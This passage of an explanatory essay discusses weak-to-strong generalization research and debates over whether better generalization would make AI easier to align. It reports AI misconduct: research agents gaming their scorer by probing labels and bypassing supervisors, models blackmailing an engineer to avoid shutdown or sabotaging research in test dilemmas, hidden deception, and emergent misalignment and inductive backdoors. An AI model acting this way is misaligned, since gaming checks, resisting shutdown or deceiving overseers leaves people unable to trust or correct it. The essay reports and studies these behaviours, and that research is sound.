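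The researchers' remedy was a confidence loss, which rewards the student for standing by its own answers:

L = CE( f(x), (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x) )

For a yes-or-no question x, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. The student's own rounded answer, f̂_t(x), is 1 if f(x) exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The researchers set t so that half of each batch counted as "yes". CE, the cross-entropy, measures how badly the student's probability fits the target, which is the second argument. The weight α starts at 0 so that the student first learns what the task is, then rises over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students.

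Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.9. With α at 0, the target is 0.4, so training pulls the student towards "no" even if the correct answer is "yes". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student still answers "yes".

This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. Students still agreed with their supervisors when the supervisors were right, but copied fewer of their mistakes. The loss slightly hurt the performance of smaller students.

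The confidence loss relies on the student's early predictions, which are sometimes not worth keeping. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 supervising Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. On science questions, the confidence loss raised PGR from 46% to 61%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it lowered PGR from 4% to −11%, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor. The paper's own method trains the student to predict which questions it can answer, and relies more on weak labels for the rest. It reached a PGR of 65% on the science questions but only 15% on BoolQ.

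### Two ways the test may be too easy

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and the real problem that could make their results too optimistic. The first is that future models will probably find it easy to imitate people. The large models in the experiment had no special practice at predicting small ones, and larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. A superhuman model that has read much of what people have written could predict a human supervisor's judgements very well, including the mistaken ones.

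This temptation is stronger than the one in CoinRun, where running right earned the same reward as getting the coin. Here imitation earns more than the correct answer does, because the labels contain the supervisor's mistakes. (For the same reason it is not strictly goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback.)

The researchers tested what happens when imitation is easy by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is an extreme case, since no real model will have its supervisor's answer in front of it, but another experiment had a similar result. Students that could reproduce their supervisor's mistakes exactly barely improved on it, while students whose supervisor made equally many random mistakes did much better. So the supervisor's accuracy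 is not enough to predict how well the student will do, and human mistakes are often far from random.

The second difference is pretraining leakage. The models' training data probably included human discussions of questions much like those in the tests, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out, whereas superhuman knowledge will not appear in human writing. Burns and colleagues checked this with image models trained on unlabeled pictures. They used AlexNet, an older classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise a student built on one of these models. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. Leakage therefore can't explain the whole effect, though classifying photographs is very different from judging whether a plan is safe.

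*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on hundreds of snapshots of language models taken during pretraining. Early snapshots failed to outperform their supervisors, but later ones succeeded, and the change was fairly abrupt. This fits the view that weak labels draw out what a model has already learned. It also means that the method offers little for concepts the model did not learn in pretraining.

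People may also be able to label only easy cases correctly. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles labeled with the correct moves, then tested them on hard ones. The models did about as well on the hard puzzles as without the training, or slightly worse.

### Knowledge is not a goal

All these experiments measure how accurately a model classifies or predicts, not what an agent does. Burns and colleagues hope to draw out a concept such as honesty or safety, build a reward model from it and use that to train an agent. They say this requires a pretrained model with no long-term goals of its own that it could be hiding. The concept must also be natural enough to the model for weak labels to bring it out, and it must remain reliable when an agent optimizes against it.

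Even if all of that holds, the result is a judge that gives good feedback, as Millidge had in mind. Soares's objection would remain, because the agent in CoinRun received correct feedback and still learned the wrong goal. Weak-to-strong generalization would help only indirectly. A judge more reliable than its human supervisors could score behavior in unusual situations where a proxy goal and the intended goal diverge, and developers could then train the agent on those situations.

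A strong student may also make errors that its weak supervisor cannot detect. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), weak models taught strong ones to prefer harmless replies alongside a conflicting objective. One version rewarded the student for harmful choices, and another added examples of helpfulness to its training. The paper examined the cases that students got right without the conflict but wrong with it. In the reward-modelling experiments, roughly a fifth or more of these errors were on cases within the strong model's knowledge but outside the weak one's. This share grew as the gap in ability widened, and sometimes passed half with the smallest supervisor.

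A simpler explanation also fits the results that Yang and colleagues call deception. Weak labels are least reliable where the supervisor knows least, so they do the least to counteract a competing objective there. Training only on labels that were correct and confident did not help, as we would expect under this explanation, because the filter removes supervision from those cases. Yang and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to deceive, because the share of these errors grew faster than the area that only the strong model knew. But weak supervision could produce the same pattern without any intention to mislead. The errors are worrying even if they are unintended, because the supervisor would not catch them. Adding an intermediate model between supervisor and student reduced the problem somewhat.

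### Theory and better methods

Theorists have since worked out why a student can outperform the labels it learns from. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on how far it can do so:

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C · √(disagreement between student and supervisor)

A student can improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, but training on the supervisor's labels reduces disagreement. Something has to stop the student before it imitates perfectly. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes one explanation, in which the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. When training stops also matters. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied simple two-layer networks and found conditions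 in which the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's. Under those conditions, cutting the supervisor's error to a tenth cuts the student's to about a hundredth. With other stopping times or tasks, the improvement may no longer be quadratic, or may disappear.

In practice, choosing which labels to use has brought large gains. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label was correct. They then trained the student only on the most trusted labels. When a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model taught a 13-billion-parameter one to answer general-knowledge questions, randomly chosen labels produced 12% of the improvement that correct labels would have brought, and trusted labels produced 96%. This measure is stricter than PGR in one respect, because it starts from the untrained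 student's score rather than the supervisor's and so excludes what the student could already do.

But the filter needs correct labels from a similar task, and it worked less well when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also depends on reading the supervisor's activations, which developers cannot do with a human supervisor.

Other researchers have moved from labels to reinforcement learning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) finds that models whose training reward quickly reaches its maximum tend to memorize, and to give correct answers that their reasoning does not justify. These models generalized from weak feedback only if they were first trained on worked reasoning. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) measures how the weak model's behaviour changed during its own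 training and uses that change to adjust the size of the student's updates, instead of making the student match the weak model.

### AI agents take over the research

Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had both worked on the 2023 paper, returned to the problem at Anthropic with Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chat replies people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days and cost about $18,000. Burns and colleagues had reached a PGR of about 0.1 on this kind of task, though with different models and data.

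One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the strong model's activations for a signal that stayed consistent when the two replies swapped places. It then gave most weight to the weak labels that agreed with this signal. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. A third method's small-scale success did not carry over when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained only half a point, which is within the range of chance. The researchers suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's preferences well enough.

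In August 2026 Anthropic reported a broader experiment in which agents trained models to reduce deception, flattery of users and other common failures. The best method stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger and beat ideas from experienced researchers. Existing tests can measure these failures, so the experiment provides less evidence about behaviour that people cannot judge.

In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents also cheated. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they sometimes changed a single answer to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Sometimes they tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On the coding task they ran the programs to see which ones worked, bypassing both the weak supervisor and the strong student. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and found new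 ones after blocking the old. Unlimited scoring may also have inflated the 0.97 by letting the agents keep adjusting their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues recommend testing whatever such agents discover on entirely new datasets.

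## Whether better generalization would make AI easier to align

Sutskever, who helped lead OpenAI's weak-to-strong research, later suggested that alignment may be difficult because of how models learn. He discussed the idea in November 2025, while running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

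In the interview, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model that fixes one bug may introduce another, then bring back the first when the user complains about the second. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and said that a student who does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. He also suspected that developers design training tasks with benchmarks in mind, which would improve test scores more than performance on real work.

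Evolution could explain part of the difference, since our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning, not just better built-in knowledge. He said he had opinions about what this way of learning is but could not discuss them.

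He then applied this to alignment. He suggested that an AI's ability to learn human values is fragile, and so is its ability to optimize them. "Are these not all instances of unreliable generalization?" he asked. He wondered what would happen if generalization were much better, but said such questions were "still unanswerable".

Sutskever's question implies an argument. An AI that learns values from examples has to work out what people would want in cases the examples don't cover, and then act on those values in situations unlike its training. Both tasks require generalization, so an AI that generalizes as well as a person should do both better.

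The premises about learning values and acting on them are hard to dispute. Burns's student models struggled to learn human preferences from weak labels, and the agent that ran past the coin failed in a new situation. The conclusion is less certain, because a learner might get better at extending its skills without getting better at extending its values. Soares would expect this, since he regards an AI's goal as a free parameter.

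Sutskever did not present better generalization as a complete solution either. He told Patel that people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system pursued even a sensible aim, such as caring for sentient life, "in a very single-minded way". He also said he would like some cap on the power of the strongest systems, though he was unsure how to impose one.

### What makes human values robust

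Sutskever cites people as evidence that better generalization is possible. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without a teacher scoring every move, because she can already sense how well she is doing. Reinforcement learning researchers call this kind of estimate a value function, and the critic in the CoinRun agent was one. Sutskever considers the human value function extremely robust, with a few exceptions involving addiction.

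Sutskever suspects emotions are part of it. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Emotions are fairly simple, and Sutskever thinks this is why they still guide people well in a world very different from the one in which they evolved. Hunger is a partial exception, because it misleads people where food is abundant.

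This is weaker evidence about learning than it appears, because Sutskever believes that evolution built in many social desires, such as the wish for good standing with others. He finds it mysterious how evolution could do this. A gene can connect a reward to a smell, but no sense organ detects social standing. He considered the idea that evolution might reward activity at a fixed place in the brain, but rejected it because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the other half.

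If those desires are built in, human values are robust partly because evolution gave people a good target, not only because people learn well. If an AI learned as efficiently as a person, its developers would still have to give it a target. Sutskever used mathematics and programming to separate what people inherit from how well they learn, but he had no comparable example for values.

Patel asked whether this history might be an example of successful alignment, since an ancient part of the brain directs people towards successful mates and the newer cortex works out what success means in the modern world. Soares cites the same history as a failure, because people use contraception. They disagree because Patel has in mind the desire for status, which has lasted, and Soares has in mind genetic fitness, which most people never came to want. Developers therefore cannot tell from the comparison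 whether their own target would last.

### Errors that correct themselves

The essay *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* challenges Sutskever's suggestion more directly. Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Goodfire AI, published it in August 2026. It grew out of an online discussion in which someone asked whether people have a special ingredient that lets them generalize from few examples. Bushnaq replied that such an ingredient probably exists, but that by default it helps capabilities and not alignment.

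One of his reasons is that training rewards something other than the values developers intend. An AI with human-like empathy might pause during its millionth calculus problem to wonder whether this was the best use of its time. Training would then favour an AI that had some stranger objective and never got distracted. Human raters may also reward agreeable answers over sincere ones. An aligned AI would probably not always tell them what they most wanted to hear, so they could rate it lower.

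Such mistakes do much less damage to capabilities, because almost any training environment teaches some general skill, while only a carefully designed one teaches the intended values. If developers meant to train a model on weather data but gave it Spanish Wikipedia by accident, it would still learn a lot. Even a model that learns to deceive its supervisor has to become smarter to do it.

This matters for Sutskever's suggestion because a better learner might learn the raters' mistakes more accurately. People often see past a teacher's mistakes, but only if they care about what the teacher meant. An AI would have to care about that too, and Bushnaq points out that developers would first have to train it to care.

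His other reason concerns what happens after training. Suppose a model has wrongly learned from its data to expect the answers to logarithm problems to start with the digit 2. When it uses a wrong answer in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong. Because the model needs the right answer for what it is trying to do, it can trace the error, recalculate, and ignore the habit next time.

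Now suppose developers try to teach a model to be nice, but their data also rewards flattery. The model comes to value both doing things that seem nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice the second desire, but it won't learn from a failed simulation that the desire is a mistake. Whether it changes anything depends on what it already wants. It might drop the flattery, but it might equally drop the niceness or merge the two into something new. Bushnaq sees the same pattern in people, who try to calm their nerves before a maths test but feel no need to correct the desires that lead them to use contraception.

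The two examples show why a system could get better at nearly everything except having the right goals. Like Byrnes's argument, this one is most persuasive for a system that people no longer supervise, since supervisors could notice users becoming dependent and retrain the model. Sutskever's suggestion could still help. If a model strongly wanted to have the values its developers intended, it would have a reason to treat the flattery as an error. Better generalization might make that one desire easier to teach accurately, though it would not help if the training rewarded something else.

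### Fewer examples, with closer checks

The person whose question prompted Bushnaq's reply agreed with him that capable systems converge on similar skills but not on similar goals. They also doubted that models need better generalization to understand human values, since a model trained on billions of words has probably formed a decent idea of them already. The difficulty is getting the model to act on that idea. They thought a more efficient learner would still help, because developers could check each example more carefully for errors. Ideally, the model would connect its behaviour to its existing concept of human values instead of learning a long list of special cases.

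This claim is more modest than Sutskever's and easier to defend. It assumes only that a small dataset is easier to get right than a large one, not that a better learner would find the right values by itself. It answers Bushnaq's worry about contaminated data, but not his worry that the developers may misjudge what good behaviour is.

Another participant argued that learning from few examples and behaving well far from training are the same ability. A learner that can fill larger gaps between its examples should also be able to go further beyond them. AlphaZero needed no outside examples, so its efficiency is unlimited by that measure, but it learned from a simulator, and there is no equivalent simulator for values.

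The discussion took place under a post by Leo Gao, who co-wrote the 2023 weak-to-strong paper. Gao observed that many alignment proposals contain a step where some behaviour has to generalize, as if by magic, to cases outside training. Training on human feedback contains such a step, because developers reward answers they can check and hope the model will also behave well where they can't. Gao advised researchers to avoid such a step if they can. If they can't, he said, they should either make a strong case that their proposal needs less magic than its rivals, or test the step and understand it deeply.

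One person replied that researchers should not reject every plan of this kind in advance, because the same standard would have led them to predict that neural networks do not work. Yet training on enough text produced models that handle sentences nobody had written before. Gao's rule allows for such cases because it accepts generalization that people have tested. Sutskever's suggestion does not yet meet the rule. His company is trying to understand generalization, but he told Patel that it still had to find out whether its ideas were correct, and that a system able to learn as well as a person was perhaps 5 to 20 years away.

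### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Experiments on existing models can test parts of the argument. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved, averaged across tests of blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

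They first generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and trained the model on them. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then rewrote the assistant's answers so that it also reasoned about its ethics and values, which worked much better. Finally, they tried a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

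| Training data | Size (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the tests least, since it had no autonomous tasks and the assistant never faced temptation itself. Yet training on it matched the best result with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered too. Claude had revised every answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without that revision, misbehaviour rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

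These results support the premise that learning values is a generalization problem. Every transcript in the basic dataset showed the assistant behaving well, yet the model often failed to behave well in very similar tests. The results also show that improving the data can help, not just improving the learner, because the same model generalized much further from better data. And they give some support to the view that a small, carefully checked dataset can do more than a large one.

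Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories of AIs behaving admirably. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, by contrast, the improvement did not carry over to more realistic tests, which suggests that the details of the method matter a lot.

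The researchers do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, which is the case that worries Bushnaq most. They tested only a limited range of behaviour and do not know whether the methods will work as well on much more capable models.

### Character that holds only in some settings

Seven months later, another team at the same company gave a less hopeful account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This bears on the premise about acting on values in new situations, because a model can show the right character where its developers trained it and lack it elsewhere.

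The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found narrow effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those dilemmas. In one of the sabotage tests, Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5.

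Anthropic's August 2026 experiment with AI agents as alignment researchers found broader effects. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used and in longer audits with many turns of conversation (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*).

Good behaviour in a test is more reassuring if the model behaves well for the right reasons. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (writing as evhub, 2025) treats this as central to alignment, because people could be confident about situations they cannot check only if the model behaved well for the right reasons. He thought most models at the time were fairly well aligned, but remained very worried about later ones. Models' reasons have since become harder to see. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier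 Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and his team now puts more effort into reading models' internal activity directly.

Developers could also try to leave fewer situations untested. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training models on a wider range of decisions, including whether to evade human control and how to run the world if they had the chance. The aim is for AI to generalize ethical judgements as well as some people do. The paper also warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

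### Narrow training that spreads

The effects of training sometimes spread much further than developers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes arguing that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared.

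The code in the two versions was equally insecure, so the model must have learned from the circumstances as well as the code. According to Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview with Owain Evans, who took part in the research, Evans thinks such training sometimes changes a model's idea of the character it is playing. An assistant that secretly gives people dangerous code is probably malicious, and a malicious character would answer other questions badly too. This explanation also fits the results of Kutasov and colleagues, whose model learned more from the reasons for good behaviour than from the behaviour alone.

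Evans's explanation weakens the reply that developers could check each example. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact was harmful or identified Hitler, but together they led the model to adopt his persona. A developer who read the examples one at a time could have approved them all. Developers would need to work out what the whole dataset implies about the assistant, which is harder even when the dataset is small.

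These experiments complicate the conclusion that a better learner would be easier to align. The model trained on insecure code generalized broadly from narrow evidence, much as a person might after catching a colleague in deliberate sabotage. A better learner could draw the same kind of inference from fewer examples, so both good training data and a few unnoticed bad examples might shape its character more quickly.

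Evans currently guesses that most sophisticated behaviour in models works through such characters, rather than through a hidden alien agent beneath them. If so, developers could influence much of a model's behaviour by teaching it one coherent character. But he thinks models that exploit flaws in their scoring may be an exception, because they may have some motivation to maximize reward that is not fully part of the character.
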